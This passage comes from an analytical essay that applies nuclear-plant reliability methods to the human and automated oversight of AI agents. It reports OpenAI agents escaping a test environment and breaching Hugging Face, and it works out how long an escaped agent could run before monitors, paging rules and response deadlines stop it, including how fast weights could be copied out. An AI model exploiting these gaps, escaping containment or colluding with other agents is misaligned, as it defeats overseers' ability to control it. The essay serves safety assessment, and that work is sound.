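A crew can also make the right diagnosis and then operate the wrong control. The handbook gives a 0.003 chance of this for a row of similar controls distinguished only by their labels. With 30 minutes for diagnosis, the total chance of failure is about 0.001 + 0.003 = 0.004. Another half-hour would reduce it only to 0.0031, so the owner would do better to rearrange the controls.

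### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

If two people each miss a problem once in 1,000 times, they will both miss it once in a million times only if their mistakes are independent. Two people in the same room, looking at the same display, are likely to be misled by the same thing, and the second may relax because the first has already checked.

THERP defines five levels of dependence between people. Each level has a formula for the chance that a second person misses a problem when the first has already missed it. If each person alone has a chance *N* of missing the problem, the formula for moderate dependence is (1 + 6*N*) / 7. This is as if the second person repeated the first one's mistake one time in seven and otherwise judged independently.

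With *N* = 0.001, the formula gives 1.006 / 7 = 0.144. The chance that both miss the problem is 0.001 × 0.144, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, 144 times the chance for independent reviewers.

| Dependence | Chance that the second person also misses | Result for *N* = 0.001 | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.051 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.144 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
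| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.5005 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

Better training does little to stop a second reviewer from repeating the first reviewer's mistakes. Even if *N* fell almost to zero, a moderately dependent second reviewer would still repeat one in seven of them. Separating the reviewers helps more, for example by having the second one start from the raw records without seeing the first one's conclusion.

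Adding people can also produce figures too small to believe. At moderate dependence, the calculated chance that everyone misses would fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with a third reviewer and 3 × 10⁻⁶ with a fourth. NUREG-1792, the NRC's 2005 guide to good practice in human reliability analysis, suggests that analysts should not normally use a joint probability below about 10⁻⁵ for all the human errors in one scenario. Something the analysts did not model, such as a sudden illness in the control room, could still cause the whole group to fail. Some analysts use a floor of 10⁻⁶ instead.

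A floor on the combined probability of human errors can determine whether a scenario stays in the analysis. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 years and leads to core damage only if three people each make a mistake, and each mistake has a probability of 0.001. If the analyst treats the mistakes as independent, the scenario's frequency is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹² a year, and software with a truncation limit of 10⁻¹¹ would discard it. With a floor of 10⁻⁵, the frequency is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ a year, and the scenario stays.

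### When people make things worse

The errors discussed so far are errors of omission, in which people fail to do something they should. People can also do something they shouldn't, which analysts call an error of commission. PRAs cover errors of commission much less thoroughly, because analysts can use a procedure to identify the actions people might omit, but they have no list of all the wrong things people might do.

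The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 became serious because of an error of commission. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the crew took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically within minutes to replace the lost water. But the crew inferred from one gauge that the system had too much water, and they had learned to avoid overfilling it, so they cut the pumps back. Nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the crew had left the emergency cooling on.

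*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators had developed a habit of handling small anomalies informally, because treating each one as a possible crisis was unsustainable. Their training covered the anomalies they expected, but not the combination that occurred.

A grace period would not have helped, because the automatic equipment was already working without human action, as the rule requires, and the operators overrode it. An analyst who modelled the operators only as an extra safeguard, with some chance of failing to help, would have left out that override, the most important branch of the accident.

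At an AI company, the nearest equivalent is a responder who dismisses a true alert, or restarts an agent that an automatic system had correctly paused. False alarms make these mistakes more likely. Suppose a monitor sends 200 critical alerts a week and only one a year is real. A responder who dismissed every alert would be right more than 99.9% of the time but would miss the real one. Colleagues would have little reason to suspect a problem before that happened.

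### OpenAI's deadlines

OpenAI introduced deadlines for human response in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

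This rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, since responders who cannot decide have to stop the agent. The 30 minutes are very different from a reactor's grace period, though. In a reactor, automatic equipment keeps the plant safe while people think. At OpenAI, the agent may carry on working while people think. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026) explains that the monitoring is asynchronous, so training does not have to wait for an investigation to finish. (OpenAI also leaves the model's training reward unchanged when a monitor flags something, because models penalised for revealing misconduct in their reasoning may learn to hide it.)

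*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes the system more fully. Detectors inside the model look for suspicious patterns, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent work, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the agent's record with network logs to determine whether to alert a person. NDTV Profit reports that when paging is switched on, high-priority alerts typically reach people within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts automatically pause the work.

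A second kind of automatic pause, triggered when nobody dismisses an alert within 30 minutes, was still under development, according to the technology news site Diario TI (*OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, 2026). It could greatly reduce the chance that a real alert fails to stop the agent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that nobody answers an alert in time, and a 1% chance that whoever answers wrongly dismisses it. Without the automatic pause, a real alert fails to stop the agent in about 6% of cases (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). With it, a real alert fails only when someone wrongly dismisses it, which happens in just under 1% of cases.

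Diario TI also reports that OpenAI can't page people around the clock for everything because of false alarms. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other work go out in working hours, and paging is off for internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Under the NRC's conditions, a designer could not count on a night shift to intervene if it receives no alarm. The August post also doesn't describe any training or drills for responders, or specify who decides if the three teams disagree.

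### A time budget

OpenAI's published figures allow a rough estimate of how long an escaped agent might keep running. Its AI reviewer checks frontier training at the end of each turn of the agent's work and whenever the agent condenses its notes. According to NDTV Profit, the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent that misbehaved just after a check could then run for 30 minutes before the next one. The alert and the decision could each add another 30 minutes, for a total of 90.

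OpenAI has also published two results on its new monitors. When it replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In September, a model in a live training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it 3 minutes later.

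The table assumes that responders take their full 30 minutes to decide. Its last row compares the total with the July incident, in which at least 30.5 hours passed between the first escape and the breach.

| | OpenAI's time limits | Replay of July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape until a person has the alert | 60 minutes | About 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Decision to pause | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
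| Total | 90 minutes | 60 minutes | 48 minutes |
| How much faster than in July an agent would have to be | About 20 times | About 30 times | About 38 times |

Most of the margin of 20 or 30 comes from the long gap between the escape and the breach, and an agent that already knew its target might not need that time. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the models carried out in a few hours an attack that would have taken a skilled human hacker weeks. If the attack itself took three hours, an agent that went straight to it would only have to be twice as fast to beat the 90-minute limit.

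The paging rules could remove the margin. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday might wait until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is 63 hours, more than twice as long as the July agents took. The July escape happened during an evaluation, and Diario TI describes evaluations as falling under the working-hours rule. Automatic pauses would cover some of these cases, but OpenAI has not said what share.

Some harms happen too quickly for any of these deadlines to prevent them. An agent can send out a password in a second. In September the model had already reached the internet when the monitors flagged it, so the 15 minutes were how long OpenAI took to notice that containment had failed. The company has to prevent such harms by keeping the password out of the agent's reach or by making the agent wait for approval.

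Developers can also give responders more time by slowing the agent down, much as a reactor designer does by adding a larger tank of water. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte. An agent could copy them out over a connection of 10 gigabits a second in about 13 minutes, which is less time than it took anyone to look at the alert in the September case. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, the same copy would take 22 hours, and a responder with a 90-minute deadline would have a real chance of stopping it.

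All of this assumes that the monitor checks the agent at all. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring over three weeks in July and August 2026. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. They also found that an agent could run indefinitely before a review began. OpenAI has since expanded the system, and in October it reported that it had fixed most of the weaknesses and was still working on one repair.

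Better reviewers cannot make up for sessions that nobody reviews. If 10% of sessions get no review, the average chance of missing a problem is at least 10%, even if two independent experts examine all the rest.

### What a replay can show

OpenAI believes that the warning in the replay would have given its responders time to interrupt the agents well before they reached external services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). The replay supports part of this claim, because it shows that the new monitors detect the recorded behaviour and how quickly they do so. OpenAI could also have failed this test, and a failure would have been alarming. Repeating the replay after every change to the monitors would show whether an update had broken something.

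But OpenAI's engineers built the new monitors after they knew what the agents had done, so this replay, like those of the long-running model's misconduct, is weaker evidence about new incidents. Recorded agents also can't react, so the replay misses the possibility that live agents might notice another agent had been paused and change their plans.

The replay ended with an alert, so it did not test how people would respond. It is still a matter of judgement whether the responders would have understood the alert, believed it and paused the right workload. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay.

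One success is also very little data, since even a monitor that catches only 5% of incidents would have a 5% chance of catching the one in the replay. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of incidents of a given kind, OpenAI would need it to catch 59 in a row, none of which its engineers had used to build it.

The September case is better evidence in one respect, because the agent was live and a person responded. Business Today notes that the team could investigate while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning, and The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days. But OpenAI could report the case only because the monitors caught it, so published response times leave out any escape that nobody noticed.

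Random checks can partly correct for this. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its first detectors pass on to the AI reviewer anyway. If the detectors overlooked the same kind of misconduct on 20 separate occasions, the chance that at least one would reach the reviewer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For misconduct that happened once, it would be 5%. (Frontier training and internal Codex use skip the first detectors and go straight to the reviewer.)

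In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI says its fixed tests measure known risks. It treats adversarial auditing, in which people or models look for new failures, as a separate method. A replay belongs with the fixed tests, so a safety case would also need adversarial auditing.

### Can anyone count on human oversight of AI?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Supporters can point out that in September a person was looking at the problem within 18 minutes. A pause also usually causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so responders can afford to be cautious. But Ben Green, who studies technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to do the overseeing that such rules assign to them, and that the rules then make faulty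 systems look acceptable.

The Hugging Face incident gives some support to each side. OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models were responsible. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* (2026), thezvi calls this "a total lack of oversight" and concludes that OpenAI "just didn't look". If so, no one was watching, and OpenAI can largely solve the problem by monitoring evaluations, as it now does. But The Decoder relays a Reuters report that evaluations produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. Extra alerts would add to that difficulty unless they were very accurate.

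Experiments suggest that people who review an AI system's work often miss its errors. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with suggestions from a chatbot. Doctors who received only correct suggestions scored 85% on average, while those who received some suggestions with deliberate errors scored 73%, even though all the doctors had been trained to use AI. The trial was small, and a doctor weighing a diagnosis is in a different position from an engineer warned that something may be wrong.

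How much human reviewers help also depends on which cases a company shows them. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2025), Kale, Zhang and colleagues tested monitors on agents that misbehaved covertly. Reviewers helped most when they saw only the cases that an automated monitor had already flagged, which raised the share of misbehaviour caught by about 15% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. OpenAI's system also shows reviewers only flagged cases, which is a point in its favour, but it means they cannot catch misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

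Asking people to approve every action seems to work badly. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often users missed a harmful one, but a person who approves nearly everything is unlikely to read each request closely. Anthropic built an automated reviewer to take over many of these decisions, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

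If two reviewers each miss 20% of problems, 4% of problems get past both when the reviewers are independent, and 6.3% when they are moderately dependent. Dependence matters less here than it did for the reviewers who missed one in 1,000, because both figures are far too high for a safeguard against a catastrophe.

Long-running agents make the reviewer's task even harder, because OpenAI found that checking their actions one at a time is not enough. A responder with 30 minutes may have to understand several days of work. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. When customers use its most capable models, its monitoring system can already pause a conversation, but it does not routinely send the case to OpenAI's staff. A safety case for customer use would have to rely on the automatic pause or on customers' own security teams.

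A safety case for OpenAI's system would need to estimate how likely a responder is to wrongly dismiss a real critical alert or answer it too late, but none of these studies measures this. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's October post gives no detection rates for the monitors either. A company could measure how often its responders make these mistakes by sending them realistic fake incidents without warning. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to their screens.

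The number of drills limits how much credit the company could claim for its responders. With 95% confidence, 30 drills without a miss would show that they fail less than about 10% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 such drills, and showing the 0.1% that THERP assigns to a reactor crew after 30 minutes would take about 3,000, or more than eight years at one a day. Until a company has such a record, its safety case could assume that responders fail at least 10% of the time, and give them no credit in scenarios where the harm would occur before they could stop the agent.

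## What if one cause defeats several safeguards?

Two or more safeguards can fail from one shared cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, two backup pumps may both fail because one technician fitted the wrong seal to each, or because they stand in a room that floods, as happened to generators at Fukushima. An analyst who ignores common-cause failures can wrongly judge a dangerous scenario rare enough to leave out.

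Suppose a plant loses grid power once in ten years and has two diesel generators, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If the generators fail independently, both fail once in a million demands, so the plant loses the grid and both generators 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁷ times a year. That is below the NEI 18-04 cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the designer could leave the scenario out of the licensing events. But if one generator failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other generator, such as contaminated fuel, both fail about once in 10,000 demands. The scenario's frequency is then about 10⁻⁵ a year, 20 times the cut-off.

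### One failure at a time

Reactor designers guard against breakdowns with the single-failure criterion, the rule that a safety function must still work after any one component fails. They suppose that each component in a system fails in turn and show that the rest can still do the job. This is a large part of why plants have at least two trains for each safety function. Designers can apply the rule without failure data, and a reviewer can check fairly easily whether a design meets it.

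The designer assumes everything else works, but one cause can disable several safeguards. The American regulation counts several failures "resulting from a single occurrence" as one, so a burst pipe that soaks two pumps would be a single failure. But IEEE 379, the industry standard for applying the rule, leaves out shared causes such as design errors, manufacturing defects and maintenance mistakes. Quality control, testing and training are meant to prevent those. If two pumps have the same faulty seal, the plant can lose both, even if the designer has correctly shown that it would survive losing either one.

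A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975 had this effect on a much larger scale. A worker was using a candle to check for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall, and the flame set fire to the foam that sealed the hole. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables.

Cables for backup equipment ran close to the cables for the equipment it backed up. One of the two reactors running that day lost all its emergency core cooling systems, although the fire never reached most of the pumps. The crew used other pumps, including one that normally served the control rods, to keep the core covered with water, and no fuel melted. In 1980 the NRC adopted rules that require owners to separate the cables of redundant equipment, for example with a barrier that resists fire for three hours.

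Civil aviation similarly requires that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point to the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of one faulty sensor. Even for faults that really are single, the rule's effectiveness depends on how well designers search for hazards.

### The beta factor

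To put a number on shared causes, analysts usually start with the beta factor, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause disabling the whole group. It is still the default model in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). For two identical trains that each fail with probability *q* on demand, the chance *Q* that both fail is

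*Q* = ((1 − β)*q*)² + β*q*

The first term is the chance that the trains fail for separate reasons, and the second is the chance that they fail from a shared cause. With *q* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0009², or about 8 × 10⁻⁷, and the second is 10⁻⁴. The second term makes up more than 99% of the total.

| Number of identical trains | β = 0 (independent) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
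| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

At β = 0.1, adding a third train reduces the chance that every train fails by less than 1%. The model somewhat understates the benefit, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every train. Later models allow a cause to disable only some trains. If only half the causes that disabled a given pair also disabled the third train, adding the third would halve the chance that all of them fail, which is still far less than the thousandfold reduction expected if trains failed independently.

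Reducing β therefore helps more than adding copies. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, recommends channels that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies, signal paths and power sources. A plant might have one pump driven by electricity and another by steam.

Early analysts had little evidence about how often shared causes occur. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), the first full PRA of American reactors, used the geometric mean of two bounds, a lower one that assumed the trains failed independently and an upper one that assumed they always failed together. For two trains with *q* = 0.001, this gives √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³), or about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

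Critics, including a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis that reported to the NRC in 1978, called this choice arbitrary. The formula also amounts to setting β equal to √*q*, so shared causes would account for about 3% of the failures of a pump that fails once in 1,000 demands, but only 0.3% for a pump that fails once in 100,000. If anything, one would expect shared causes to account for a larger share of the more reliable pump's failures, because better maintenance prevents ordinary breakdowns but not floods.

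Analysts now estimate β from operating records where they can. For example, records for pairs of pumps might show 180 occasions when one pump failed alone and 10 when both failed together. That makes 200 pump failures, 20 of them from shared causes, so β = 20 / 200 = 0.1. A single plant has too few joint failures for such a count, so the NRC maintains a database for the whole American industry, and the Nuclear Energy Agency runs an international data exchange. Analysts then have to judge whether an event at another plant could happen at their own.

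When analysts lack records, they can score a design against a checklist of defences, such as physical separation and staff training, and convert the score into a value of β. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives generic values of roughly 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values where components share their environment, design or maintenance.

British regulators also limit the reliability a designer may claim. Under ONR's principles, claims about common-cause failure should not in general be better than one failure in 100,000 demands. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. Three independent trains with *q* = 0.001 would on paper fail together once in a billion demands, but the designer could not claim that figure. A designer who needs to go beyond the limit has to add a system of a different kind. The Sizewell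 B plant in Suffolk, for instance, has one protection system that runs on software and another that uses magnetic components.

### Programs that fail together

Software makes the problem worse, because two copies of a program make the same error whenever they receive the same input. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026), a company's paper about its own product, cites operating experience as evidence that such faults are the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear controls. One remedy, called N-version programming, is to have separate teams write programs to the same specification, run them all, and take a majority vote. It works best if the teams make different mistakes.

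John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, without consulting one another. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the test cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently.

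Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had offered an explanation the year before, which is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Programmers who have never met can still trip over the same awkward piece of geometry. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to an AI that writes code and another that checks it:

chance that a flaw escapes = (average rate of flaws) × (average rate of misses) + covariance

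The covariance is positive when the writer tends to introduce a flaw in the same cases where the checker tends to miss it. An analyst who multiplies the two averages leaves out the covariance.

AI agents now make it easy to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the same entry test the students had faced. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from a few kinds of bug, which the researchers traced to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

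Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average in a million tests, while a vote among three failed 131 times, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been 115 coincidences across the 1,128 possible pairs, or about 0.1 per pair. A trio contains three pairs, so it would have failed only about 0.3 times in a million tests. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of three, compared with the factor of more than a thousand expected if failures were independent.

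### What AI safeguards have in common

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that none of the company or national AI frameworks they had examined mentioned diversity or defence in depth (the use of several layers of protection). Developers have since started describing their safeguards as layers. OpenAI, for example, now relies on alignment training, monitoring and security measures together, though these three layers can still have a lot in common.

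| What the safeguards share | How one cause could defeat several of them |
|---|---|
| Base model | A model fails to recognise a disguised request, and so does a monitor built on the same model |
| Training data | Models from two companies learn the same mistake from the same public text |
| Infrastructure | One stolen administrator's password lets somebody switch off the monitor and open the network |
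| Evaluation methods | Developers improve the refusals and the monitor against one list of attacks, and both miss a new kind |

Buying the monitor from another company helps with the first row, but much less with the second. Ghanem points out that companies train on overlapping public data, so models from different companies can still make the same errors. He expects ordinary code analysers and mathematical proofs to restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, because they work differently from a learned model.

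Shared evaluation methods are easy to overlook because they affect the evidence about the safeguards, which may themselves be quite different from one another. If 1% of real attacks are of a kind that the test set leaves out and no safeguard stops, at least 1% of attacks get through, and the developer's test results won't show this.

Many copies of one model can also fail at the same time because they share the same flaws. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same model, and each has a 1% chance per day of receiving dangerous advice from it. If the errors are independent, at least one hospital is affected on 63% of days, but all 100 are almost never affected on the same day. If the errors all come from one flaw, all 100 are affected together on 1% of days. The average is one hospital a day in both cases, so an analyst who looks only at the average will miss the risk of a day when patients can't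 be sent to an unaffected hospital. Copies that can communicate may also act together, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three large sets of answers to find out. The first contained 349 models' responses to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and the second contained 71 models' responses to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For the third, they had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

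For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with the one time in three expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

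On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture by about 8. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy:

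similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each answer and for whether two wrong answers are the same.

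Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation reflects accuracy, but when the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge still showed a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65. In a separate analysis of 130 models, they found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, a developer who replaces an old monitor with a better one may get fewer misses but a higher β.

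These results need some caution. Leaderboard questions sometimes have a wrong answer in the key. If two good models both gave the right answer to such a question, the researchers would record a shared error. These false errors make up a larger share of the recorded errors of accurate models, which make fewer real ones, so they could explain part of the trend. The multiple-choice questions also tested knowledge and reasoning, which is a different task from detecting an agent that is trying to escape.

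Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared models with the majority view of 100 people per item, which gives a richer standard than a single answer key. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for instance whether one contradicts the other. On the main set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong together on 51, when independence predicted fewer than one. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39, and a formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

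effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

This figure can never exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, however many similar judges somebody adds. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best single member on 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People disagreed on many of the items, so the error rates are weak evidence about clearer tasks, but the nine models were plainly far from independent.

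### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Models can make the same mistakes because their developers train them in similar ways. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques for making models behave well. They give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

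Three of the seven techniques are cheap to add to current training: learning from people's ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and learning from a weaker model's supervision. Dung and Mai found that these share almost all their weaknesses. All three could fail if:

- capabilities advanced very far or very suddenly;
- the model learned early to fake good behaviour;
- training on one narrow bad habit spread into general misbehaviour;
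- checking a task was nearly as hard as doing it;
- the model behaved well in training and carried the wrong lesson into new situations.

The last two techniques that rely on AI feedback or supervision could also fail if AI systems colluded.

Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge; in representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal patterns behind a behaviour. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly defeats both is that a model learns the wrong lessons from training. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose model or that the two techniques combine well.

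Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They identify which weaknesses techniques share but not how likely each weakness is, which matters just as much. Two techniques that share six one-in-a-million weaknesses are safer together than two that share a single one-in-ten weakness. They also leave out monitoring and containment. A network barrier has little in common with a training method, so a developer who combines the two could have a much stronger case that the safeguards fail independently than Dung and Mai's table suggests.

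### Could anybody set β for AI?

A developer might have three safeguards against misuse, each of which misses 5% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.05³ = 0.0125% of these requests, or one in 8,000. If 20% of each safeguard's misses instead come from shared causes that defeat all three (β = 0.2), those causes alone let through 0.2 × 5% = 1%, and separate failures add 0.04³, or less than 0.01%. About one harmful request in 100 then gets past all three, which is about 80 times as many as if the safeguards failed independently.

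Halving every miss rate would only halve this, to about 0.5%. Reducing β from 0.2 to 0.02 would cut it to about 0.11%. Adding a fourth safeguard that could fail from the same shared causes would make almost no difference.

The value of 0.2 is invented, and few people have tried to find a real one. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, estimated β from Kohli's panel. They assumed that each reviewer misses 10% of faults and calculated that a β of 0.46 would reduce nine votes to about two independent ones. The guidance in IEC 61508 gives a range of 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse electronics. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the comparison indicative because Kohli's judges were not auditing anything, and they note that the shared component could be smaller.

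Kohli's results suggest that a single β cannot describe both a pair of judges and the whole panel. The judges were wrong about 32% of the time, and at that rate the same method gives a β of about 0.49 for a pair. If a shared cause always defeated all nine judges, that β would mean they were all wrong together on about 158 of the 1,000 items, but the actual number was 51. Dividing 5.1% by 32% gives a β of no more than about 0.16 for the whole panel. Reactor analysts met the same difficulty with groups of more than two trains, so they developed models with more than one parameter.

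For the three safeguards, values of β from 0.05 to 0.46 give a combined miss rate of 0.26% to 2.3%. That range is too wide for a precise estimate, but even the lowest figure is about 20 times what the rate would be if the safeguards failed independently. A reviewer therefore has good grounds to question a safety case that simply multiplies the miss rates together.

A developer could measure β for its own safeguards, and could collect joint failures much faster than reactor engineers can. It would send each of 10,000 harmful test requests to all three safeguards and record every result. Records from ordinary use would not be enough, because a request that the first safeguard blocks never reaches the others. Each safeguard would miss about 500 of the test requests. If the safeguards failed independently, one or two requests would get past all three. If 100 did, β would be about 100 / 500 =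 0.2.

Ghanem proposes testing an AI that checks another AI's work by comparing how often it misses flaws the other AI introduced with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. If it misses 20% of the other AI's flaws and 5% of the rest, joint failures are four times as common as they would be if the two AIs failed independently. He presents this comparison as a way to test his argument, and says nobody has yet measured the effect across AI systems that build, defend and attack software.

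The result would apply only to the safeguards and attacks in the test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI judges, warns against assuming that its correlations hold for larger or different panels. It also notes that the most advanced models make fewer errors, so its estimates for them rest on fewer examples. A developer would learn little more from 10,000 slight variations on one attack than from a single attack.

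A harder problem is that attackers can choose the attacks that safeguards are most likely to miss, whereas a pump's failure rate doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Suppose one attack in ten is difficult, and each safeguard misses 41% of difficult attacks and 1% of the rest. Each then misses 5% overall, as before. Even if the safeguards have no component in common, all three miss 0.1 × 0.41³, or about 0.7% of attacks, because the same attacks are difficult for each of them. An attacker who has learned which attacks are difficult will use only those, and 0.41³, or 6.9%, will get through.

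An analyst with no data could assume β = 1 and count all safeguards that share a model as one safeguard. The miss rate in this example would then be 5%, which is pessimistic for random attacks but still too low for an attacker who picks attacks that are hard to detect.

### OpenAI's rule on a single compromise

A developer can also use a deterministic rule instead of estimating β. OpenAI described such a rule in August 2026 for the environments where it trains and tests its models. It said it had designed its network controls so that a single compromise of a workload, or of a service supporting it, "does not, by itself" open the internet or other internal networks to unauthorised access.

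This is close to the single-failure criterion. For each component of the environment, a reviewer could suppose that an agent has taken control of it and check whether another barrier still works. The reviewer could do this without knowing how often such compromises happen, which nobody knows.

However, the second barrier is less reliable than the comparison suggests. Unlike a broken pump, an agent that has got past one barrier can keep trying to get past the next, and it may have gained passwords or a better view of the network. If each barrier alone stops 99% of attempts and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If getting past the first raises the chance of getting past the second to 30%, the chance that both fail is 0.3%, or 30 times as high.

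Much also depends on what counts as one compromise. If both barriers run the same software, a single flaw could open both, just as a single fire at Browns Ferry damaged the cables of several cooling systems. The American definition of a single failure would count everything that follows from one occurrence as one failure. OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether its rule works the same way. The company has at least reduced some shared causes by removing shared services that might be vulnerable and cutting back permanent access rights.

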